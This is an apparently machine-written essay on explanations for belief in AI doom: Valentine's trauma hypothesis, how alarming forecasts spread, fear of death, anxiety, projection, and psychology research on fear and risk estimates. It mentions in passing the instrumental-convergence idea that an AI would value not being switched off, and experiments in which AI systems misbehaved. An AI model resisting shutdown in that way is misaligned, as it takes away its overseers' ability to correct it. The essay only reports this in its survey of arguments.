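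But that qualification leaves him with a problem. If AI systems become more capable each year and people sound more worried each year, they may be reacting to the systems rather than to each other. To show that people are making each other more afraid, someone would have to find their talk becoming more fearful during a period when nothing relevant had changed, or find them treating the same amount of progress as more and more alarming.

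One exchange under the post shows how hard it is to tell from talk alone whether a group's fear is based on evidence. A commenter wrote that AI was about one key insight away from closing half the remaining distance to human-level ability. Valentine replied that he had heard such claims for as long as he had been in the community, and that they had always been a major source of fear. Another person pointed out that someone who said "two key insights" in 2010 and "one" in 2025 might have been right both times, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrived in between. Someone who remembered only the mood of the two statements would think nothing had changed.

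The commenter who made the forecast gave a similar history. A year earlier, they would have guessed that four or five breakthroughs were needed, most of them unknown. One had since come, with models that reason through problems step by step, and after months of experiments the commenter had a specific idea of what was still missing. They may be wrong about that, but they had a reason for changing their estimate.

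### Alarming ideas spread without trauma

In the comments, Valentine says repeatedly that he isn't attached to the trauma hypothesis. He mainly believes that predictions of doom spread further because they predict doom, whether or not they are true. Trauma is his best guess at why this happens, and he says he doesn't know another equally concrete explanation.

This second claim is about the selection of ideas, and it could hold even in a community where nobody had a traumatic childhood. People hear many ideas about AI and repeat some of them. If they repeat the alarming ones more often, then after a few years the ideas in circulation will be more alarming, even if nobody has lied or developed a more anxious temperament.

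An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Two forecasts circulate on a forum, one putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the other at 50%, and the evidence supports them equally well. Each starts with ten mentions. Each mention of the 10% forecast prompts one new mention in the next round, while each mention of the 50% forecast prompts two because it is more gripping. A newcomer reads every mention posted in a given round and averages the figures.

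| Round | Mentions of the 10% forecast | Mentions of the 50% forecast | Share that are grim | Newcomer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 67% | 37% |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 42% |
| 3 | 10 | 80 | 89% | 46% |
| 4 | 10 | 160 | 94% | 48% |
| 5 | 10 | 320 | 97% | 49% |

After five rounds, the grim forecast has been mentioned 32 times as often as the milder one, and the newcomer's estimate has risen from 30% to 49% without any new evidence. A newcomer who counted forecasts instead of mentions would still say 30%. So would everyone else if critics persuaded people to drop half the repetitions of the grim forecast, because mentions of both would then grow at the same rate. The newcomer's estimate can never rise above the grim forecast of 50%, since repetition only changes how often people hear each existing forecast. For the mood to darken indefinitely,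 as in the Shepard tone, somebody has to keep producing grimmer forecasts. The crying infant would do that, but so would ambition or an honest change of mind.

In a company where people instead repeat the hopeful forecast twice as often, the newcomer's average falls to 11%. One commenter who tried to improve on Valentine's argument similarly said that ideas about enormous stakes spread well whether they promise doom or salvation. The commenter added that people can't feel the difference between a one-in-a-million chance and no chance, so a huge stake can get serious attention on very little evidence.

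Real readers do more than count, and Valentine grants that LessWrong cares a great deal about truth, which limits what can spread there. But some alarming claims escape that check. The commenter who thought AI was one insight away refused to name the insight, because publishing it might help somebody build the AI. Another user objected that nobody can refute a scary idea that stays hidden. Valentine said he couldn't tell whether the claim was an honest report of a complicated model or a catchy idea that drew strength from other people's fixation with doom, so he treated it as a "maybe" and mostly ignored it. The commenter's caution was reasonable, but it left readers with an alarming conclusion and no reasoning they could dispute.

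The way forecasts of powerful AI's arrival reached people is better evidence for selection. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, told Valentine that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought it was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. Valentine was surprised, because almost everything he heard was about the next few years. A third person explained that the scenarios with the earliest dates had their own websites, and that *AI 2027* also had animations and a YouTube video. A footnote on its front page gave its authors' central estimates as somewhat later than 2027, but footnotes reach fewer people than titles do.

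Habryka agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines and gave a good reason for it. If AI might arrive within three years, governments need to act now, whereas they can deal with slower scenarios later. Someone replied that this might justify some extra attention to short forecasts but wasn't why they were popular, and that their popularity is unlikely to bring them the strategically right amount of attention. That seems right, and it also shows that Valentine's claim about selection can be true even when the people involved are calm, sensible and acting defensibly.

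Valentine also thinks most listeners hear a 10% probability as either "it will happen" or "it won't." Someone who spreads a 10% scenario so that people take it seriously may therefore leave the public expecting it to happen.

He also thinks the community's way of recruiting makes this worse. In his view, the community has tried for about two decades to frighten people into action, and it asks them to frighten others in the same way. Each recruit then becomes another source of repetitions. And if a community accepts that scaring people is justified whenever the danger is dire enough, anyone who wants attention has a reason to say the danger is that dire.

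Selection can also affect members who feel no dread. Valentine's gut impression is that most people involved in AI safety have the emotional pattern. He says that if enough people have it, they will shape what seems important to everyone, and the result will look like objectivity. A calm reader of the site can weigh each argument fairly and still get a skewed picture if frightened people chose which arguments she sees. Nobody has measured how many people have the pattern, so this remains a possibility.

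A reader of the 2022 post described a more competitive version. Whenever a new model came out, many of this reader's friends proclaimed the end of the world, and each tried to seem more worried than the others because worry implied they were clever enough to see the danger. Ordinary vanity would be enough to push a group towards alarm in this way.

### Did so many researchers have the same childhood?

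The bluntest objection to the 2025 post came from a commenter who said that reading such arguments was close to giving them a "postverbal trauma". They said that building a superintelligence without reliable ways to shape its behaviour is dangerous, whether or not Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and others "were held as a baby". They also found the trauma hypothesis implausible because a wide range of accomplished researchers had set out arguments, collected data and concluded that the current course of AI carries a serious risk of extinction. For trauma to explain this, most of those researchers would need to be traumatised, and the trauma would need to distort their judgement on AI but not on subjects where events have already tested it.

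The objection is strong against the idea that trauma produced the belief. Hinton and Bengio became known for building neural networks, and their careers did not depend on LessWrong. It would be a remarkable coincidence if so many people with such different lives had suffered the same injury in infancy and expressed it as the same technical opinion. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the belief if they all got it from the same few books, but even then they had the expertise to notice the books' mistakes.

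The point about other subjects is weaker than it looks, because forecasts of extinction can't be checked until it is too late to learn from them. A researcher who is wrong about an experiment finds out within months. The same person could therefore reason carefully in the laboratory but not about the distant future. However, this lack of correction would allow any bias to persist, including optimism and loyalty to an employer, so it doesn't particularly support the trauma explanation. Valentine did not answer this part of the objection directly.

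He answered the main charge by saying that the commenter had misread him slightly, and that the difference mattered. He was claiming that bad psychological influences seem to be at work, and that it is harder to tell what is real when they are strong enough. He did not mean that AI risk is a non-issue and all projection, and he puts the chance of that only slightly above zero. He thinks most of the community would put it lower still, but he has seen "shockingly basic things" turn out to be projection. In another comment he said the degree of doom was probably "exaggerated but not fabricated".

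So trauma no longer has to explain why Hinton is worried, only part of the difference between how bad things are and how bad they sound. In another exchange that helped to draw this distinction, a commenter asked whether Valentine would still suspect trauma if *AI 2027* had been written by people who had never heard of LessWrong. Somebody replied that it might not change much, since LessWrong users could still be the ones spreading the forecast. The commenter then imagined a forecaster called Jane, who has never heard of LessWrong and publishes a very short timeline. If her forecast fails, her mistake can hardly come from a pattern among LessWrong users, though the commenter granted that such a pattern might explain why they passed it on. Valentine had earlier said that he was less interested in who made the predictions than in the advantage a prediction gets from being grim.

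A commenter cited evidence from outside the community, namely experiments in which AI systems had misbehaved and the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, in which hundreds of researchers and company leaders called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The commenter said that cranks are persuaded by arguments experts can see are wrong, and that the statement ruled this out. Valentine replied that someone can have a panic attack in a burning building, and that you learn nothing about the panic by proving there is a fire. He is right that both can be true at once, but a childhood injury isn't needed to explain why someone in a burning building believes there is a fire. The better the evidence of fire, the less of that belief is left for the injury to explain.

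The commenter also noticed that Valentine's reply relied on the distortion being overwhelming. If it is merely strong, good arguments and experiments still matter, even among people who are upset. When Valentine asked where he had switched between two positions, the commenter answered "between an overwhelmingly strong effect and a pretty strong effect". Valentine thinks the risk is almost certainly not all projection, which seems to commit him to the weaker claim.

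### What changed after 2022

One reader called the 2025 post a "significantly improved version" of "Here's the exit". The reader thought it made a similar point but had responded to the criticism and was much more reasonable about what Valentine could claim to know. In 2022 he told people who were stressed about AI that they were hallucinating. In 2025 he introduces the idea with "Suppose" and says he isn't sure that anything like this is happening at LessWrong. He tells readers who are confident in their view of AI that it makes sense to ignore the idea as a distraction that is hard to falsify, and he says people need an honest way to check it before they act on it.

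The 2022 post had annoyed another reader, who said it projected a story onto "me and us" and that the new post did so less. They liked one of Valentine's comments even more, in which he said he couldn't tell a sound but unexplained forecast from a catchy one. This reader thought he was describing a process that anyone could discuss from the outside, along with the limits of his own view. Telling someone they are caught up in a trauma narrative without answering their arguments gives them no way to show that you are wrong.

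After this change, no fact about anyone's infancy could refute Valentine's broader claim, because he would be content if the trauma hypothesis turned out to be false and something else made alarming ideas spread. One commenter said that even if the predictions were distorted, they saw no reason to single out trauma as the cause. Valentine replied that something must have made him think of trauma, just as something must have led a detective to name a particular suspect, and that asking what it was would be more useful than demanding a justification in advance. In a later comment he partly explained this, saying that he had seen trauma work this way before and that it was his "go-to default".

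Other commenters on the post had different default explanations. One thought belief in doom gave people an excuse to neglect their own problems, and another thought believers wanted to belong to a specially enlightened group. Valentine also found the wish to belong a plausible cause, and thought observation could show how much of the fear came from it and how much from trauma.

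## Other emotional explanations that have been offered

Several alternatives to Valentine's trauma hypothesis also attribute belief in AI doom to something other than evidence. They propose different causes, some of which don't involve fear.

### Fear of one's own death

Valentine's father offers a rival explanation, that scares about the end of the world come from a fear of death that people can't face. As Valentine describes it in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, the suppressed fear colours a person's sense of the world, and the person then turns a plausible concern into a threat to everyone's existence. If his father is right, the fear produces the belief as well as the dread, because someone who could face death would consider the same problem serious but not world-ending.

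The anthropologist Ernest Becker based a theory of human behaviour on the fear of death in *The Denial of Death* (1973). He thought people cope with knowing that they will die by devoting themselves to something that will outlast them, such as a nation, a religion or a body of work. His theory could explain both why some people dismiss AI doom and why others give up their careers to fight it. Human extinction would destroy nations, religions and books too, so people who cope this way have a strong motive to reject AI doom. But preventing extinction is about as large a project as anyone could join, and joining it might make a short life feel permanently important.

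Like trauma in the wide sense, fear of death is too common to explain why only some people dread AI, so something else has to direct the fear towards AI. One reader of "Here's the exit" traced their youthful dread of nuclear war to their own mortality, and their fear had apparently focused on whatever threat people were discussing at the time.

Some people in the community openly connect death and AI. One commenter estimated their chance of making the critical contribution to alignment at 1 in 10,000 at most, but thought even this could make it worth being unhappy now, because they might live for a million years if everything went very well. Someone who expects that much from a good outcome loses far more than a normal lifespan in a bad one. Fear of death does contribute to these people's concern about AI, but they are aware of this and have concluded, after thinking about death, that AI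 may determine when they die.

### An excuse, or company

A commenter on Valentine's 2025 post thought that doom appeals to many people because it excuses them from dealing with their own problems. If the world is about to end, an overdue bill hardly matters. The commenter described people who spend hours on videos and podcasts that blame everything on capitalism, systemic racism or the decline of civilisation while their dishes go unwashed. On this view, belief in an apocalypse is an even better excuse, because it makes every other problem look small. It can also make people feel brave. LessWrong users admire "staring into the abyss", meaning facing unpleasant truths, and someone who thinks about extinction all day may believe they are doing that while they avoid tasks such as opening their letters.

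This explanation involves almost no dread. The person holds on to the belief because it brings relief. This supports the idea that something besides evidence inflates the belief, but not the idea that old pain is behind the fear. It also suggests different advice from Valentine's, since the person should probably get on with everyday chores like washing the dishes.

Valentine reports hearing people say that there is no point in saving for retirement because they won't live that long. That could be an excuse, but a sincere believer would say the same thing and have good reason not to save. And some people in the community aren't using AI risk as an excuse to avoid work. In the same thread, one of them described working 50 to 70 hours a week, taking two to four weeks of holiday a year, and fixing whatever psychological and social problems got in their way. They said they would work about as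 hard if their timelines were fifteen years longer.

Another commenter thought people found companionship in believing in short timelines. In their view, the modern world offers few shared hopes, rationalists feel the lack badly, and worrying together gives them a little of what they are missing. The commenter called it "huddling around the fire, in the big open dark night". A person who stops believing what their friends believe will stop working on what their friends work on, and will no longer quite live in the same world. The commenter said people usually admit this when someone points it out, then go back to talking as if they held their beliefs purely for the stated reasons.

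If so, outsiders should give agreement among friends somewhat less weight as evidence. But loneliness would hold people to whatever their group believed, so a lonely person who joined a group of optimists would become an optimist. The commenter, the same grim one who expected dangerous AI later than most, also used loneliness to explain belief in short timelines, not belief in the danger itself. In the commenter's view, others were too happy to understand how badly alignment research was going.

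### Paranoia and an anxious temperament

In *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a LessWrong user looks for the cause of belief in AI doom in mental disorder. The essay starts with everybody's tendency to notice bad news more than good, which probably exists because ancestors who watched for predators and food shortages were more likely to survive. The writer then suggests that people with a strong need for control, or little tolerance for uncertainty, may be especially prone to fear powerful AI.

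The essay's writer then compares believers who see AI as waiting to betray humanity to people with paranoid personality disorder or persecutory delusions. Those who compulsively read AI news or hoard supplies remind the writer of obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalised anxiety disorder. The writer compares those who treat AI as a god to people with schizotypal personality disorder or paranoid schizophrenia, and says that people who see themselves as prophets show a grandiosity common in bipolar mania.

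The essay contains no survey, interviews or case histories. Its only evidence is these resemblances, and some of them are poor. Clinicians define a persecutory delusion as a person's conviction that others mean to harm them, held despite strong contrary evidence. People who believe in AI doom think everyone is in danger, and at least some of them change their minds. The co-writer of *AI 2027* who was glad to see his forecast lengthen had moved it by about a year over the previous twelve months. The usual case for AI doom also does not require a machine that hates anyone, since a system with the wrong aim could kill people who were merely in its way.

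The writer makes an exception for the Cold War, arguing that fear of nuclear war was reasonable because the weapons existed and people could see what they did, whereas a hostile superintelligence is still hypothetical. This is the most important step in the essay, and it is a claim about AI, not about anyone's personality. A man who built a bunker in 1962 and read about missiles every night might have had an anxiety disorder, but there were still missiles in Cuba. Whether a frightened AI researcher is more like him or like a patient with a delusion depends on whether the danger is real, which a diagnosis can't establish.

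The essay is more plausible when it drops the diagnoses. The writer observes that many people who worry about AI also worry deeply about climate change, economic collapse and social decay, and suggests that their fear of AI is part of a gloomy outlook. A commenter on "Here's the exit" similarly thought the pattern sounded like an anxiety disorder of the kind treated with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. Some people are simply more anxious than others, which explains fairly well why two people can read the same essay and only one of them loses sleep. This explanation doesn't require an injury in infancy or a fear of death. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether anxiety also raises a person's estimate of a risk.

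Temperament is a weaker explanation for the change on LessWrong in 2022, since the people who were alarmed in April had the same temperaments in March. Anxious newcomers might have joined, or the new AI systems might have given anxious members something to worry about. In the second case, the systems explain the timing of the change, while temperament explains who was most alarmed.

One worried member of the community partly feared that the whole thing was "a form of group mental illness". They wrote that a "pathological obsession with groundless abstract prediction" might have brought the group together, along with an intuition, left over from sad childhoods, that people shouldn't believe powerful actors who say they are safe. This explanation is more specific than most of the others. A child who learned that the adults in charge were lying might well grow up to distrust assurances from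 an AI company or an AI.

Other parts of the same person, though, thought the ideas simply made sense. They reported that the calmer and more grounded they felt, the more acknowledging AI risk seemed "the healthiest thing that I do". This is some evidence that anxiety wasn't sustaining the belief, as with the reader of "Here's the exit" who still believed after the dread had passed. It is only one person's judgment of their own state of mind, and they may have felt calm because they had just settled the question in a way their friends would approve of. But they had looked honestly for an emotional cause and given it some weight, and they still came back to the arguments.

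### Human motives projected onto machines

Other critics think that people who fear AI imagine it as a certain kind of human. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that despots want to conquer because of how natural selection shaped the human brain, and that a machine has no such history. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and said it doesn't supply the goal. He found it telling that so few "techno-prophets" imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anybody.

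Pinker's main complaint is that people have confused being clever with wanting power, a mistake that a calm person could make. He does call the fear a waste of emotional energy, and in a later chapter he adds that disaster scenarios will always find "a worried, technophobic, or morbidly fascinated audience".

The people Pinker criticises mostly agree with him that a clever system could have almost any goal. They infer that it need not be ambitious or care about people. They add the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that systems with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as energy, money and not being switched off. A machine whose only goal was to pick strawberries would still have a use for more land. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew this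 idea.

That is a little unfair, because in 2015 he did consider a system so intent on getting energy that it disregarded human safety. He answered that engineers would have plenty of time to add safeguards, since progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". He also doubted that anyone would ever have enough economic motivation to build a machine that could match the human mind. Those were real arguments about AI, but they look weaker now that several large companies are trying to build such a machine. The charge of projection is less convincing without those arguments.

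The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the charge more personal in a BuzzFeed essay of December 2017, which *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) excerpts at length. Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang argued that technologists take it seriously because they already know technology companies, which behave the same way. He wrote that when Silicon Valley tries to picture a superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". He accepted that the fears were "probably genuine" but thought they reflected the attitude that men like Musk and Bill Gates had taken towards their own goals.

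Chiang therefore holds that the fear comes from projection rather than evidence, and that other people should discount it. But he also thinks the companies really are that dangerous. In *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), a critic pointed out that someone who wanted to show the AI fear was absurd should have argued that corporations don't have such power. Chiang spent the rest of his essay arguing that they do. If an organisation made of human beings can pursue a goal without regard for the consequences, that is some reason to think a machine could.

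Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, replied partly as a psychiatrist. He is reluctant to conclude that patients are projecting unless he knows them very well. He describes a patient who says she thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she unconsciously hates them herself and finds it more comfortable to attribute the hatred to him. The husband turns out to be abusing the children.

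Alexander also thinks that anyone can invent a story of projection about anything, and he offers several of his own. In one, Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was a superstar who drew university funding away from the humanities. In another, Watson and Crick imagined a molecule made of two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. The stories fit their subjects well but have no bearing on whether black holes or DNA exist.

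He objects on historical grounds that the worry didn't start in Silicon Valley. He credits the theory to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Yudkowsky, and says the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking took it up before the technology billionaires did. This counts heavily against Chiang's account of where the idea came from, but Chiang could still be right about why Musk in particular found it easy to believe.

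A commenter complained that Alexander hadn't answered Chiang on AI itself. Alexander said he would if Chiang ever made an argument about it. The commenter then cited Chiang's remark that superintelligence is so vague an idea that it might as well be a kindly genie or a mathematician lost in abstract proofs. Someone else replied that if a superintelligence could equally well take any of a billion forms, it would be odd to assume that most of them were safe to live with. Other readers thought that Chiang was really writing about capitalism, using AI to introduce the subject, and that Alexander had missed this.

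Chiang later offered a different explanation, telling Ezra Klein in an interview that most fears about technology are best understood as fears of "how capitalism will use technology", according to University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. On this view, a warehouse worker who dreads AI may really dread what his employer will do with it. In a *New Yorker* article from the same period, he also argued directly against the idea that AI systems could keep designing better versions of themselves without end, which is the kind of argument Alexander had asked for.

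### Fear of a strange future

Robin Hanson, an economist who once shared a blog with Yudkowsky, thinks people fear AI partly in the way they fear strangers. In his view, some people are repelled by the idea of a metal mind. Others fear change, and because they know so little about what future AI systems will be like, they fill the gap with their fears. When they hear that AI may soon become both very powerful and very different from them, they respond with the fear people generally have of what is different.

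Hanson's explanation applies to experts as well as to the public, because nobody, including the people who will build them, knows what the AI systems of 2040 will be like. It is therefore hard to dismiss by pointing to frightened computer scientists. But the tendency he describes, like fear of death, is too widespread to explain why some well-informed people expect extinction while their colleagues don't.

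Hanson also examines the fears one by one, from those he considers most reasonable to the stories in which AI destroys humanity, and argues that many are unfounded or overblown. These arguments can be judged separately from what he says about prejudice.

### Panic and hoax

Some public figures have described the alarm as a mass emotion. In a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, the investor David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said, "I think this is becoming a panic," and urged people to calm down and look at the issue rationally. He said the election season gave political actors a reason to amplify the fear. He thought AI's risks could be managed, and that companies unable to make their products safe should step aside for others who could. Sacks has invested in technology companies,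 including SpaceX, so a critic could just as easily attribute his calm to his financial interests.

*Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that Trump instead spoke of "a sick conspiracy" while attacking Anthropic's chief executive and other industry leaders who wanted regulation. *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026), a column on the conservative site PJ Media, adds that he called the fears a "hoax", and that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. The columnist, who is not keen on regulation, thought talk of a hoax was unhelpful.

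People often allege panic and hoax together, but the accusations are opposites, because someone in a panic sincerely believes there is danger and someone running a hoax doesn't. If a chief executive is lying about the risk, his childhood and temperament can't explain a belief he doesn't hold. A hoax could cause a panic in other people, but they would be afraid because they trusted somebody, which is an ordinary way to acquire a belief.

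### When the explanations compete

Valentine told the commenter who offered the campfire explanation that their two explanations "aren't mutually exclusive". That is true of a community, where one member may be lonely and another afraid of dying. It can also be true of one person, if several causes each contribute a little.

These explanations exclude one another when someone presents one of them as the reason for a person's belief. For example, a woman might put the chance of AI catastrophe at 40% when the evidence she has read would lead an unemotional reader to 10%. Her father died last year, she hasn't filed her taxes, she has been anxious since school, and all her friends work on AI safety. If fear of death accounts for all 30 extra points, then her taxes, temperament and friends account for none of them. Yet someone who favoured any one of these theories would find its supposed cause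 in her life. If an unemotional reader of the same evidence would also say 40%, there is nothing for the theories to explain.

Some of these explanations conflict even as partial causes. If belief in AI doom is an excuse to avoid everyday problems, the believer must find extinction easier to think about than those problems, whereas an anxious person is supposed to find it unbearable. If she believes in doom because she wants company, she would have believed something cheerful in cheerful company, but a person with a gloomy temperament would have stayed gloomy there. For the explanation in Chiang's 2017 essay to hold, she would have to be ruthless and see her own ruthlessness in the machine, while for the one in his later interview, she would have to be afraid of ruthless people.

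## What psychology shows about trauma, anxiety and expecting disaster

Valentine and the writers who offer rival explanations all assume that past trauma or a gloomy temperament can make people expect disaster. Decades of psychological research, mostly on patients, students and paid online volunteers, broadly support that assumption. Frightened people tend to rate bad events as more likely, but the effect is usually modest, and hardly any of the studies cover dangers to humanity as a whole.

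### What trauma does to expectations

Psychiatrists accept that trauma, in the narrow clinical sense, can change what a person believes about the future. The fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual listed a "sense of a foreshortened future" among the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A patient with this symptom doesn't expect to have a career, a marriage, children or a normal lifespan. The fifth edition, from 2013, replaced it with the broader symptom of persistent and exaggerated negative beliefs about oneself, other people or the world, such as the belief that the world is completely dangerous.

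According to *What is a "sense of foreshortened future?"*, the manual describes the older symptom so briefly that it could mean several things. One possibility is that patients make predictions such as "I will die young" because they expect bad things in general. But these predictions are about the patient's own life. A man who was shot at twenty, and has never saved for a pension because he can't imagine being sixty, expects the rest of the world to carry on without him. If he later read that AI would kill everyone, he might find it easy to believe because it matched a feeling he already had. That is plausible, but the diagnosis alone doesn't show it.

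People with PTSD also don't seem to have an unusually vivid sense of coming disasters. In *Reduced Specificity in Episodic Future Thinking in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, Kleim, Graham and colleagues (2014) asked 50 trauma survivors to describe future events that positive and negative cues brought to mind. Survivors with PTSD described fewer specific events than the others in response to positive cues, but not negative ones. Someone who has trouble picturing good events might well doubt that AI will turn out well, simply because they can't imagine it.

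Other studies in *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* complicate this. In one, veterans with PTSD gave fewer details in response to both kinds of cue. In another, they often imagined futures that included combat. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies in which people with more post-traumatic stress cared slightly less about rewards that arrive later. That doesn't fit well with someone giving up a good salary to prevent a disaster decades away, though it fits better if they expect the disaster in three years.

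White, McManus and Ehlers (2008) come closest to testing claim 2, that fear produces or inflates the belief, in *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability*. They recruited 43 people about to start therapy for PTSD at a London clinic, 29 patients with other anxiety disorders, and 35 local people not in treatment. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various bad events were in the near future, including road accidents, muggings, the death of a friend, a famine in a poor country and getting caught in the rain.

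Patients with PTSD rated traumatic events as more likely than the untreated people did, and they were most pessimistic about the kind of trauma they had already been through. Their average rating was 37 for another trauma of the same kind, such as a second accident for someone who had been in one, and 30 for a trauma of a different kind. Patients with other anxiety disorders gave traumatic events an average rating of 24, roughly half a standard deviation below the 37. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because it sets PTSD patients' ratings for the kind of trauma they were most pessimistic about against the other patients' average for all traumas.

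The three groups did not differ measurably in how likely they thought everyday hassles, sad life events or world events were. The world events matter most because they are the only items on the list that resemble a catastrophe for other people. But the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Almost anyone would also agree that there will be a famine somewhere, so gloomy patients probably could not score much higher than the others on that question.

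If trauma affected beliefs about AI in the same way, survivors would overestimate the dangers that resembled whatever had hurt them. An infant whom nobody held might grow up to expect that people will leave. To explain why that person would instead expect a machine to kill everybody, Valentine also needs displacement, which White and colleagues did not study. They mention earlier research in which people overestimated a much wider range of dangers in the first month after a trauma, and they suggest that the bias may narrow with time. If it does, an injury from decades ago would be the least likely to make someone overestimate unrelated dangers.

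The results after therapy may support Valentine's view better. Thirty-six of the PTSD patients repeated the questionnaire after treatment, and their ratings had fallen for all five kinds of event, including world events. Their ratings of traumatic events no longer differed measurably from those of the untreated people. This fits claim 2, but the study had no group of patients who went without therapy, so the researchers can't tell how much the ratings would have changed anyway. Ratings of world events also fell even though they hadn't been unusually high before therapy, so perhaps the patients had just started giving lower ratings in general.

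### Frightened people and risk estimates

*Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. This held both for people who were fearful or angry by temperament and for people in whom the researchers had just induced the emotion. The induced cases matter for claim 2 because the fear in them definitely came before the estimate.

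Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that frightened people feel uncertain and not in control, while angry people feel certain and in control. If so, fear and anger about AI would affect people's estimates of the danger differently. A campaigner who is furious with the AI companies might put the danger lower than a friend who is frightened of them, even if both had equally unhappy childhoods.

More than twenty years later, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans recruited online. Participants answered questions about their temperament and then rated their chances of various good and bad life events. More fearful people tended to be less optimistic about their futures. The correlation was −0.39, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship, and −0.36 for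 bad events alone. Both are substantial by the standards of personality research.

The evidence for the theory as a whole was weaker. *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024) is an editor's verdict on the work before its journal publication. For example, the theory predicted that angry people would be more optimistic about bad events, but they were more pessimistic. Fearful people were still pessimistic, which is the finding that matters for AI doom.

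However, fearful participants were no more cautious when choosing between a safe and a risky response to an imaginary pandemic. The correlation between fearfulness and their choices was −0.03. *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking* (Hurd, Price and De Jesus, 2024) combined ten samples and found a similar correlation, −0.04, between anxiety and the risks people say they take. A fearful temperament may therefore affect people's forecasts more than their decisions.

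Lu and colleagues left out the fourth study, the one that induced emotions, so their results can't show that fear caused the pessimism. Many experiments taken together give better evidence on that question. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples, with 9,544 participants. The average correlation between fear and either avoiding risks or rating them higher was 0.22. It was about 0.15 in experiments that induced fear, using methods such as frightening film clips or people's own memories. It was 0.17 where people estimated how likely something was, and 0.33 where researchers compared patients who had anxiety disorders with other people. Results varied a great deal between studies, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation.

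A correlation of 0.15 in an experiment means that the frightened group differs from the other group by about 0.3 standard deviations. In a hypothetical forum whose members put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of that size would make a frightened group's average estimate about 6 points higher than a calm group's. That difference is worth knowing about, but it is too small to turn an estimate of 2% into 60%.

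Years of dread might raise estimates of danger more than a frightening picture does, which could explain the larger figure for patients. But the comparisons with patients can't show whether the anxiety or the high estimates came first. They also offer little evidence about trauma, because the patients in the studies that Wake and colleagues combined included 241 people with generalised anxiety disorder and only two with PTSD.

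Ordinary low mood, like fear, is linked to expecting bad outcomes. *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure* reports that people's tendency to expect bad events and not good ones correlates at 0.40 or more with symptoms of depression and at 0.30 or more with symptoms of anxiety, and that the link with anxiety seems to be indirect. If the same holds for AI, hopelessness would inflate p(doom) more than panic would. This is compatible with Valentine's account, since he thinks "we're doomed" is sometimes an expression of exhaustion.

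### Why a forecast about AI is different

In the surveys that Lu and colleagues repeated, people rate how their own chances compare with other people's. A fearful man might say that he is more likely than most people to have a heart attack, but the comparison doesn't apply to human extinction, which would kill everyone. The surveys measure whether people think they are unluckier than others, which is different from believing in AI doom.

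People also form their opinions about the two kinds of event differently. A participant who rates her chance of divorce spends a few seconds on it and has little to go on besides her mood. Someone who has read about AI for years can draw on arguments, some of them good, and can check parts of them with other people. Experts disagree about p(doom) partly because some of them know the main ideas in AI safety better than others do, according to research by Field cited in a footnote in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

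But the arguments also leave a lot to judgment. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, so a person has to decide whether an argument deserves 5% or 50%, and feelings could easily influence that decision. Lu and colleagues found some support for this. After they controlled for anger and happiness, fear was more strongly associated with pessimism about ambiguous events than about clear-cut ones, although the raw correlations were about equal. So a technical argument may limit how much mood affects someone's estimate, but it probably can't eliminate the effect.

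*Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia* offers a useful comparison because flying has a known safety record. People with a phobia of flying rated mishaps in the air as more likely than other people did, even though anyone can look up how rarely planes crash. They may have found crashes easier to bring to mind.

You can't tell from these averages whether a particular person is anxious. The strongest correlation Lu and colleagues found between fear and any judgement of risk was −0.39, between fearfulness and optimism. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more fearful of two randomly chosen participants will also be the more pessimistic about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A reader who concludes from a stranger's p(doom) of 40% that the stranger must be anxious will often be wrong, and more often still if fear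 is less closely related to judgements about AI than to judgements about heart attacks and divorce.

### Are sad people more realistic?

One reply is that gloomy people may be closer to the truth, since most people are too optimistic about their own lives. Psychologists call this idea depressive realism. If it is right, people who expect catastrophe from AI may see what cheerful people hide from themselves.

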